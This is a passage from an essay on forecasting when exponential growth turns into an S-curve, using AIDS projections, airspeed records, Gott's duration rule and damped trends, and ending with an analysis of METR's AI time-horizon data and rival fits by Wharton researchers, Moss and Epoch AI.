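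The growth ratios in these projections are 1.14, 0.98 and 0.85. Each is 0.865 times the one before, and repeating this step until 1995 reproduces the figure of 921. That figure nearly equals the count for 1982 because the curve is symmetrical around a peak at the end of 1988.

The journal published the study alongside two critical editorials by researchers from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the National Cancer Institute. The journal's editor said that three leading reviewers had urged him to publish the study, and that its approach was at least possibly right.

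By the end of January 1990, reported cases already exceeded the projection. The CDC had received reports of 121,645 cases, but the roughly 50,000 from before 1988 plus the projected figures for 1988 and 1989 add up to only about 94,000. Part of the gap probably came from a broader definition of AIDS the CDC adopted in 1987.

The reported total passed 200,000 before the end of 1991, before the CDC broadened the definition again in 1993, which added many cases. The total reached about 513,000 by the end of 1995. In 1995 alone, the CDC received reports of about 74,000 cases, 80 times the projected number.

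The ratios were falling, but they did not have to fall below 1. In 1989, researchers at Los Alamos reported that the total number of American cases had grown roughly with the cube of time. If a total runs 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, the yearly additions after the first are 7, 19, 37, 61 and 91, and their ratios are 2.7, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.5. These ratios keep falling toward 1 but never reach it, so the additions never peak. Six yearly counts were too few to reliably distinguish this pattern from the bell curve that Farr's method assumes.

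AIDS also develops slowly, typically about ten years after infection with HIV. Most of the 1987 cases came from infections several years earlier, and many infected people had yet to fall ill. New infections had declined since the mid-1980s, so some kind of turn in the case counts was coming, but it could not happen as quickly as Bregman and Langmuir expected.

Official projections for the same epidemic were too high. In 1986, government scientists projected 74,000 new cases for 1991, with a range of 46,000 to 92,000, and a cumulative total of about 267,000 by the end of that year. The reported total was about 206,000, so the official projection was 30% too high. Bregman and Langmuir's yearly figures imply a total of about 125,000, which was 40% too low. Because some cases are reported late, the official projection's true error was somewhat smaller.

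*Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* reports that the CDC issued four sets of projections, which started too high and gradually came down to the reported numbers. The later projections used estimates of how many people carried HIV and how long the illness takes to develop. As evidence from outside the case counts improved these estimates, the projections improved too.

### What the famous failures cannot show

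Bregman and Langmuir's projection, which put the peak of AIDS in 1988, is better known because it was wrong. The forecasts for solar power, oil and processor speeds are also famous largely because they failed. These cases show that forecasters place turns both too early and too late, but not how often they make either error.

Scott Alexander's list of premature turns in the Astral Codex Ten post from the first section has the same limitation. It includes solar power, a forecast of AI progress by a team at Wharton, and repeated United Nations projections that the decline would level off in countries with falling birth rates. He calls the list a hall of fame, and it includes only forecasts that were wrong. Suppose people make 10,000 growth forecasts, of which 1% announce the turn far too early and 3% far too late. The 100 early calls would be enough for a very persuasive list, even though late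 calls were three times as common.

Repeated forecasts also make failures harder to count. The IEA drew its flat line in edition after edition, which could count as some twenty failures or as one mistake made twenty times. If a trend grows for nineteen years and turns in the twentieth, a forecaster who predicts growth every year is right nineteen times and wrong once, and one who announces the turn every year has the reverse record. The first record looks much better, but its one error may come in the year when a power company relies on the forecast to order its reactors.

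To estimate how common each error is, researchers have to choose the forecasts before knowing how they turned out. One review came closer to this by covering many quantities in the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022. According to pv magazine, the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewables, especially solar, were far too low. Because the agency did well on total demand, which grew slowly, a general bias towards low numbers is unlikely, but the review covers only one forecaster.

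A forecasting competition whose results Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published in 2000 tested how well various methods predicted the withheld final part of 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. Methods that gradually faded out the recent trend did better on average than a standard method that continued it at full strength. This favours expecting some slowdown, but not an immediate stop. But the forecasts reached at most six years ahead, and few of the series resembled solar power or an epidemic.

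A 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues comes closer to the observer's problem because it predicted later costs using only the data available at earlier dates. It tested several formulas on 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. Assuming that costs would keep falling exponentially worked almost as well as the best formula, which linked costs to the total amount produced so far. This supports extrapolation for costs, but it doesn't show how often production stops growing early. The sample also includes only technologies with records of both cost and production, so it probably contains too few that people abandoned after a promising start.

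## Using knowledge from outside the data and stating the forecast

Track records help an observer decide how far to trust extrapolation in general, but they don't show whether a particular series is near its turning point. To judge that, the observer usually needs a fact from outside the series, such as the number of households in the country.

### Limits from outside the series

Suppose the observer's quantity is the number of households, in thousands, that own a new kind of appliance. It has reached 3,200 and still doubles every two years, and the country has 32 million households. If every household will eventually buy one, the count is at 10% of its ceiling. The table shows three of the S-curves from earlier sections, each with this level, this ceiling and this current growth rate:

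| Curve | Turning point | 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | in 5.7 years | in 11 years |
| Gompertz | in 5.5 years | in 20 years |
| No damping until halfway | in 4.6 years | in 8 years |

The turning points from the logistic and Gompertz curves were 18 years apart when the observer had to estimate the ceiling from the data, but two months apart when the ceiling was known. Even with a known ceiling, the final stretch is still uncertain, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that a forecaster may also need to know whether the curve is symmetrical.

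The number of households is a maximum, but the real ceiling may be lower. Many households never buy a dishwasher, for example. If only half of households will ever want the new appliance, the logistic turn comes in 3.2 years instead of 5.7. An apparent maximum can also be too low, as population would be for mobile phone subscriptions, which outnumber people worldwide.

An epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, but measuring how the disease spreads can give a better estimate of the ceiling. R₀ is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Sandberg and colleagues use this share, the herd immunity threshold, to estimate the ceiling. In the standard model the final total is higher, because people already infected keep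 infecting others after the threshold is reached.

Case counts alone don't determine R₀, because it also depends on how long people stay infectious, which doctors can learn by following patients. If an epidemic doubles every five days and people are infectious for five days on average, the simplest model gives an R₀ of 1.7, a threshold of 41% and a final total of about 69% of the population. If they are infectious for ten days, R₀ is 2.4, the threshold is 58% and the final total is about 88%, even though the early case counts are the same. Sandberg and colleagues caution that estimates of R₀ are highly uncertain early in a new epidemic, when forecasters need them most. The formula also assumes that people mix at random and don't change their behaviour, but people do change it, as they did in Spain in March 2020.

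A forecaster who knows that an input is about to run out can date a slowdown even when nobody knows the ceiling. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every two years because its computing budget and the capacity it gets per dollar each double every four years. If the government can afford to raise the budget at most eightfold, the budget has three doublings left, which will take 12 years. After that, capacity will double only every four years. A chart of total capacity does not show that this slowdown is coming, because it does not separate the two causes of growth.

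### When one technology replaces another

A physical limit usually applies to one technology, while the observer may care about a total that a different technology could carry further. Airspeed records are a good example:

| Year | Record (km/h) | Aircraft | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 77 | Blériot XII, propeller | – |
| 1939 | 755 | Messerschmitt Me 209, propeller | 9 years |
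| 1945 | 975 | Gloster Meteor, jet | 18 years |
| 1965 | 3,330 | Lockheed YF-12A, jet | 11 years |
| 1976 | 3,530 | Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird, jet | 135 years |

By the spring of 1939, the speed record had risen only about 6% since 1934. Engineers knew one reason: propeller tips move faster than the aircraft and lose much of their thrust as they approach the speed of sound. A forecaster who put the ceiling for piston-engined aircraft at about 800 km/h would have been right for decades. In 1969, a heavily modified Grumman Bearcat set a new piston-engine record of 777 km/h, 3% above the 1939 figure.

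By then, jets had more than quadrupled the overall record. The first jet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, flew in August 1939, four months after the Me 209 set its record. No curve fitted to past records could have shown that jets were coming, but someone who followed engine research might have expected them, because Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in 1930.

Suppose each technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before, and a new technology takes over every ten years. The total then doubles about every three years on average, although it flattens once a decade. An observer who fits an S-curve during a flat stretch may estimate the current technology's ceiling correctly and still underestimate the total by a factor of ten within a decade and a hundred within two.

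Kurzweil relies on such successions when he argues that computing will keep growing exponentially. When engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further without losing the vacuum, transistors took over. Around 2001, he expected flat chips to reach their limits within 10 to 15 years and three-dimensional ones to follow. Manufacturers began selling memory chips with stacked layers in 2013, but most processors still have a single layer of transistors.

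A succession can also end. Nobody has beaten the Blackbird's record in fifty years. In the Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids, Scott Alexander counts three or four generations of technology up to that point. He writes that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the last one, about 3,500 km/h, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. He calls that last technology the ramjet, though the Blackbird's engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. Kurzweil's explanation is that communication increasingly meets needs that people used to travel for. Both explanations involve demand as well as physics. Faster flight was possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967.

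Anyone who finds that a technology is close to its limit should check whether a successor already works in a laboratory, how high the successor's limit is, and who would pay for it. In 1939, the answers were all reasons to expect a much higher record, but in 1976 the successor had no likely funder, which was a reason to doubt one.

### A rule for complete ignorance

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for cases where an observer has no idea what limits the trend. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account of how he thought of it. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so he had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. If he was, the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later, within that range.

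The rule follows in a few steps. Let t be the trend's age and T its total duration, which nobody knows yet. If the observer looks at a random moment, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within s more years if T is less than t + s, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + s). The probability of that is

1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

If s equals t, the result is one half, so a trend that has lasted ten years has an even chance of lasting at least another ten. Gott made this argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993) and used it to estimate with 95% confidence that the human species will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total.

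Another name for the rule is Lindy's law. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after a 1964 article about the regulars of Lindy's, a New York deli, and their predictions of how long comedians' careers would last. But people use the name for two different claims, as Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out. In Gott's version, the median remaining lifetime equals the age so far. In Mandelbrot's, the average remaining lifetime does. Both cannot be true, because Gott's version allows such long lifetimes that their average is infinite. If Mandelbrot's version always holds, the chance of an end within s years is higher:

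1 − (t/(t + s))²

Alexander applied the rule to AI in 2026. He dated the trend from 2019, the year when, by his account, most people say the era of scaling up AI models began, and put the chance that it ends within two years at 22%. The median version of the rule gives that figure, since 2/(7 + 2) is 22%. But he introduces the rule as a claim about the average, and the average version gives 40%.

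The start date matters even more. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* offers several candidates:

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of an end within two years, median version | Average version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 21% |
| 2017, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
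| 2019, the era of scaling | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2022, chatbots | 4 years | 33% | 56% |
| 2024, models that reason step by step | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Under Alexander's own version of the rule, someone who thinks the present trend began with a speed-up in 2024 should therefore give it only an even chance of lasting two more years. The rule doesn't help choose between the rows, so the observer has to decide which past changes were large enough to count as the start of a new trend, which is the trend-break problem again.

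Here, a trend ends when its pace changes in either direction. Alexander writes of the time until a mysterious trend "changes shape", which could mean speeding up as well as slowing down. The 22% therefore covers both possibilities, not just the chance that AI progress will slow down.

Ord argues that a trend's age carries information about its future because the observer learns from its survival. Suppose a trend has the same unknown chance of ending every year. Each year it survives is evidence that this chance is small, although the actual chance has not changed. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the same problem with an urn that contains an unknown mix of black and white balls. If every mix was equally likely at first, then after n white balls in a row, the next ball is black with probability 1/(n + 2). If each year of the AI trend since 2019 counts as a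 white ball and the trend's end counts as a black one, the chance that the trend ends within the next two years is 20%, close to Alexander's figure.

Other mechanisms give different numbers. Ord describes one from Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's health rises and falls at random until it reaches zero. Under this mechanism, the median remaining lifetime is three times the current age, and a seven-year-old trend has a 12% chance of ending within two years.

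### Objections to the rule

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's rule is useless for most of the things Gott applied it to. One of Caves's examples is a woman on her 50th birthday. According to the rule, she has an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

In 1999, Caves compiled a list of 24 dogs owned by people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule, each bet was an even chance, and Gott could expect to win $3,000 in all. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six dogs had died by 2008.

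Caves agrees that the rule holds for a dog picked at random, as long as nobody knows its age. Half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives. But once the owner mentions that the dog is twelve, the prediction depends on how long dogs usually live. If S(x) is the share of them that live at least x years, the chance that a dog of age t survives s more years is

S(t + s)/S(t)

This equals Gott's t/(t + s) only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, which means there is no typical lifespan. Caves therefore accepts the rule only for things without any identifiable time scale.

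Alexander's illustration has this problem. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign saying it last erupted ten minutes ago, and concludes that it will quite likely erupt within the hour. The formula gives 60/70, or 86%. But Old Faithful in Yellowstone erupts about every hour and a half, and a visitor who knew that would expect a longer wait.

Exponential growth towards a fixed limit has a time scale too. When the lilies in the French riddle have been doubling for 26 days, the rule gives only a 13% chance that they will stop within four more days, but the owner knows that they will have filled the pond by then. The rule is more reasonable when the size of the pond is unknown.

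Gott has tested his rule on large samples. He listed the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day in 1993 when his paper appeared. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within the rule's 95% range. In *Space Longevity*, Gott gives a success rate of 94.55% for the 313 world leaders in power on the same day. These samples included plays and leaders of every age, so Caves would expect the rule to pass. The range is also very wide, from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times that age. For a leader who has been in office for four years, it extends from about five weeks to 156 years.

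Ord shows that estimates of this kind are always well calibrated in one sense. If someone estimates the remaining life of every person in a population once a year, and always gives the person's current age, half the estimates will be too high and half too low. But they will still be inaccurate, because those for children will be decades too low and those for old people far too high.

We can identify some time scales of AI progress from facts such as how long data centres take to build and how much money investors can provide. Alexander accepts that such knowledge should come first, and reports that forecasters who study it expect the current pace of scaling to last for another few years. He offers his 22% to people who distrust models based on this knowledge. For them, I would treat the figure only as a reasonable warning against announcing that the trend will end this year, which has a one-in-eight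 chance under the rule.

The rule that a trend should be about halfway through its life works even less well when applied to levels, where it would put a quantity about halfway to its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so halfway up is the least likely place to find it. A logistic curve takes about 13 of its early doubling times to climb from 1% to 99% of its ceiling, and spends only 24% of that time between 25% and 75%. Sandberg and colleagues do accept the rule, with caution, for estimating the date of the turning point when the starting date is known.

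### Forecasting with the phase unknown

An observer who still can't tell the phase can forecast with several curves at once. Suppose the current level is 1, something important happens when it reaches 4, and the early doubling time was one year:

| Curve | Level after one year | Level after two years | Reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.00 | 4.00 | after 2.0 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 1.82 | 3.08 | after 2.6 years |
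| Logistic, ceiling 5 | 1.67 | 2.50 | after 4.0 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 3 | 1.50 | 2.00 | never |

The logistic times come from the formula

t = log₂[4(L − 1)/(L − 4)]

where L is the ceiling and t is in years. With a ceiling of 10, the bracket is 6, and log₂ 6 is 2.6. Doubling the ceiling from 5 to 10 brings the date forward by 1.4 years, but removing the ceiling altogether brings it forward by only another 0.6.

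The observer can now give each curve a probability. If these are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from top to bottom, the quantity has a 70% chance of reaching 4 within three years and a 90% chance within five. The average date is undefined because one curve never reaches 4. Reporting only the best curve would also leave out information that a planner needs, such as the 10% chance that the quantity never reaches 4.

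The phase matters more when the threshold is farther away. All four curves reach a level of 2 within one to two years, so a forecast for that level hardly depends on which curve is right. The exponential reaches 40 in 5.3 years, but the other three never do. People who argue about a distant threshold are therefore arguing mostly about the ceiling, even if they cite the current doubling time.

### How errors grow with the forecast span

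The table assumes that growth follows one of the four curves exactly, but real trends deviate from these curves. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, measured how much, using the costs of 53 technologies. For each past date, they calculated the average yearly change over the previous five years, extended it from the cost at that date, and compared the forecast with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts that looked up to 20 years ahead.

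Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk. Each year it moves by a constant amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shocks. If the forecaster has m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which is multiplied by the number of years forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, the second term is larger.

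Solar panels had yearly shocks of about 15%. For a technology with shocks of that size and ten years of data, the formula gives these typical errors, after a correction for having to estimate the size of the shocks too:

| Years ahead | Typical error, up or down |
|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | a factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | a factor of 2.1 |
| 20 | a factor of 3.7 |

Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as this simple formula implies. They attribute the difference to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next. Once the model accounted for this carryover, it described the errors well at every span. Trend breaks occurred in their data, but they were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless.

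However, their selection of technologies favours extrapolation. They began with 66 and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full period, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The test shows how large extrapolation errors are for technologies that kept improving, but it is weaker evidence of how often improvement stops.

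Outside information doesn't always help either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) later compared simple extrapolation with Wright's law (the formula from the previous section that links costs to total production) and found that their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If total production grows exponentially, both methods predict the same steady fall in cost, so production figures would help mainly when production departs from its own trend.

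### Damping the trend

Another way to allow for an unknown turn is to let the forecast growth rate fade. Suppose a quantity grows by b doublings per year. A damped forecast adds b·φ doublings in the first year, b·φ² in the second and so on, where φ is a number a little below 1. The total stays below b·φ/(1 − φ) doublings.

The observer's quantity grows by half a doubling a year, a pace that would multiply it by 32 in the next ten years. The ten-year forecast is 22-fold growth with φ at 0.98 and less than 8-fold with φ at 0.9. With φ at 0.9, total growth never exceeds 23-fold over any horizon. In both forecasts, the growth rate falls by a constant proportion each year, as it does on a Gompertz curve. Choosing φ therefore means choosing a ceiling, and the early data hardly help with that choice.

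The evidence for damping comes mainly from forecasting competitions. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie tested the method in 1985 on 1,001 series from an early competition and found it more accurate than methods that continued a straight line, particularly for forecasts further ahead. Results from the larger competition of 2000, described in the previous section, also favoured damping. But these tests usually compared damping with a straight line on an ordinary scale, so they are only weak evidence about exponential growth.

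Farmer and Lafond's data are closer to the observer's problem and support less damping. They found no significant tendency for progress to fall short of the trend up to 11 years ahead. Over longer spans, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though this result rests on fewer technologies. The two findings are compatible if short, erratic trends often arise by chance and so fade, while long, steady ones usually have a lasting cause. On that reading, the observer should damp the trend heavily with three noisy years of data but only lightly with thirty steady ones.

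### A short procedure

Before looking at new data, the observer should write down:

1. the rival curves, with a probability for each
2. an observation that would come out differently under each curve
3. the date by which that observation should be available

In the threshold example, the exponential and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 5 differ by 0.26 doublings after one year and 0.68 after two. If a single reading has an error of 0.25 doublings, as at Waterloo, and the observer knows today's level well, one reading after two years will be enough to tell the curves apart. By then, the exponential would already have reached the threshold. Averaging four independent readings taken around the one-year mark would halve the error, which is roughly enough to tell the curves apart.

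If even one year is too long to wait, the observer needs evidence from outside the series. For the household appliance, the observer could ask people who don't own one whether they would ever buy one. For a technology near its limit, a working prototype of the successor would count as evidence if the observer says in advance what it has to achieve and by when.

Writing the forecast down also makes it harder to keep a favourite curve by refitting it after it fails, as one could have done with the doomsday formula every decade. Suppose the readings after one year average 1.8. That result counts against a ceiling of 3, fits a ceiling of 10 best, and leaves both the exponential and a ceiling of 5 possible. The observer should lower the probability of a ceiling of 3, keep the other three curves, and set the date of the next test.

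## A current test: AI capability trends from 2019 to 2026

Forecasters have been publicly running a test of this kind on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has estimates for models released since 2019. Its data present most of the difficulties described in the earlier sections. The growth rate may have changed, nobody knows the ceiling, METR has changed its set of tasks twice, and one group of researchers says the turning point has already passed.

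### How METR estimates a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and his colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 (Kwa et al., 2025). They wanted a measure with no maximum, unlike a test score, which can't exceed 100%.

METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

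p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, h is just under 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the curve falls slowly. The predicted success rate is still 40% on a 24-hour task. This makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely, because an error of five percentage points in the success rate near 12 hours changes the estimate by about 40%.

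The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can work by itself. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

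### Three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and published new doubling times. The last column of the table extends each of them from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 hours, about a month of work:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | early 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | mid-2027 |
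| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

The doubling time shrinks as the start date moves later, which suggests that growth sped up, but this doesn't establish 89 days as the new rate. As with the trend-break tests for productivity, choosing a start date after seeing the data makes a break look more certain than it is. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no range for the doubling time since 2024.

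The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, it was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, although most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. The correction changes the doubling times much less than the horizons, because a 20% reduction in the latest horizon is only a third of a doubling. Dror Poleg, who tracks the chart on his website, reports later METR doubling times, based on 26 models, of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

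The long tasks add a larger uncertainty, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the acceleration of 2025. The horizon doubled about six times between early 2024 and late 2025. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR assumes, the newest horizons could be too high by up to one doubling. Removing a full doubling would raise the doubling time from 89 days to about 107.

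The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* accepted the faster pace but expected it to end in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had been quickly raising the share of their computing used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that share is large, it can't keep growing at the same pace, much like the computing budget in the previous section.

### The Wharton sigmoid

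Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had led the field from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

METR's estimates for models released just before and after the turning point were 94 minutes (OpenAI's o3, in April) and 109 minutes (xAI's Grok 4, in July). The fitted ceiling is twice the level at the turning point, so it must be close to 200 minutes, and the last model in the data had already reached 173.

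Ge and his co-authors also offered a reason to expect a plateau. They divide a model's ability into two parts:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

The function b(d) is the base ability of a model released on date d, and r(d) is its ability to reason, or work through a problem in steps before answering. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to do this, which first appeared in September 2024. Each function is an S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fit puts the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, scaling up models was producing smaller gains than before, and reasoning kept the overall curve rising for a while. Growth would then end without another breakthrough of that size.

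They prove that a product of several S-curves can grow exponentially at first and level off only after the last one turns. This fits Kurzweil's account of computing as a series of S-curves. But the proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and a logistic curve's rate only falls. The product can therefore keep growing after one curve has turned, but its growth rate can't rise. The fitted model can produce the faster growth since 2024 only because the reasoning term switches on partway through.

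The paper calls continued exponential growth plausible and says it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone." It also lists weaknesses in its method, including that it judged every curve by the same data used to fit it.

### Fitting in minutes or in doublings

METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the horizon in minutes, minimising the squared error. A 20% miss is 32 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon and 0.8 minutes for one with a 4-minute horizon. Squared, these errors are 1,024 and 0.64, so the first counts 1,600 times as much.

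Ten of the 15 models therefore had almost no influence on the curve. If the curve missed every model by the same percentage, the five released in 2025 would contribute more than 90% of the total squared error. Their horizons were 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes, which lie fairly close to a straight line when plotted in minutes against release date. A logistic curve is almost straight around its midpoint, where it is steepest, so a fit in minutes puts the midpoint near these five models.

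METR's uncertainty range was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. Both ranges span a factor of about four, which is a reason to fit the logarithms of the estimates. Using squared error in minutes would make sense if the estimates were all uncertain by about the same number of minutes.

The Wharton comparison of how well the curves fit has the same problem. The logistic curve typically missed by 5 minutes and METR's exponential by 18, but METR had not fitted its curve to minimise misses in minutes. A version of the two-part model with exponentials instead of S-curves had a mean squared error eight times that of METR's line. Yet that version can match METR's line almost perfectly if the reasoning term is set close to zero, so its larger error must come from the different fitting method and is not evidence against exponential growth. Ge and his co-authors themselves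 call such comparisons unfair.

### The models that came next

The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. By then, METR had already published a higher figure for a model the fit left out, and two more followed by May:

| Model | METR's estimate | Compared with a ceiling of 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.6 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 4.8 times |

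The first estimate comes from the same suite of tasks as the fitted data, but it is weak evidence by itself because its range starts at 110 minutes. The other two come from the newer suite, which gave higher figures for recent models. The largest increase METR reported from the old suite to the new one was 55%. Raising the ceiling by that much puts it at 310 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. The gains had not begun to shrink either. On the new suite, Opus 4.6 added about 400 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320, more than all the progress from 2019 up to Opus 4.5.

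In his Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids, Scott Alexander put the Wharton fit first on his list of forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early, with a chart marking the next released model beside the fitted curve. He also argued that anyone who expects AI progress to stop short of some worrying level should either model the causes of that progress, such as data centre construction, or accept a default like the duration rule.

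He is right about the logistic curve, though he calls it a prediction of the likely path, while its authors offered it as a plausible alternative. They also proposed a cause in their two-part model, which should be judged separately. That model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. If horizons had doubled every seven months from the 50 minutes that METR first measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, they would have reached less than three hours a year later. Opus 4.6's horizon was four times that long. The new models therefore exceeded both curves in the dispute, and the seven-month exponential was too low, although its critics had suggested it might be too high.

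The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML under a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats that the turning point has passed and that the paper aims to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. The abstract does not respond to Alexander or mention the later models. Calling exponential forecasts fragile is fair, but the newer models are now evidence against the sigmoid as well.

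### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested a wider range of growth curves. His statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, as examiners do with students and questions. Straight-line growth in ability (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve all fitted the data almost equally well.

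The curves give widely different forecasts. Moss calculated when each would reach a horizon of 125 years, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming. The average date was July 2032 for the straight line, June 2030 for the power law and December 2029 for the quadratic. The S-curve almost never reached that level.

METR staff replied that data back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly faster power law. Moss refitted his curves to the longer series, and little changed. He had also tried a hyperbola, but his estimate of the date when it reaches infinity hardly moved from the range he had assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

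Unlike a population, a 50% horizon could be infinite, because a system might succeed more than half the time on tasks of every length. In his January note, Kwa considers this a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially. But nobody can yet measure how much faster. He writes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing only the assumption about this acceleration can move the date of the first automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

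### Epoch AI's out-of-sample test

A fairer contest makes each curve predict data it has not seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

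Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and compared their predictions with later releases. It repeated this, adding one release at a time, until the end of the series. Before looking at the results, it chose the average error over the six months after the fitted data as the main score.

On the first three measures, accelerating curves did better than a single straight line. A pair of lines did best, one for models that reason in steps and one for models that don't. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate of growth. It reached the same broad conclusions after preparing the data in four different ways, such as including only record-setting models or only the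 main numbered releases.

This is better evidence of a speed-up than the three doubling times, because each curve was tested on releases that came after the data it was fitted to. The pair of lines that predicted best still benefited from hindsight, since researchers in 2026 knew that reasoning models had mattered, just as Kahn and Rich knew that American productivity growth had switched between two rates. The comparison also could not have detected a plateau, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling. It shows that progress sped up around 2024, but not how long the faster pace will last.

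WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

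### Equal multiples, unequal steps

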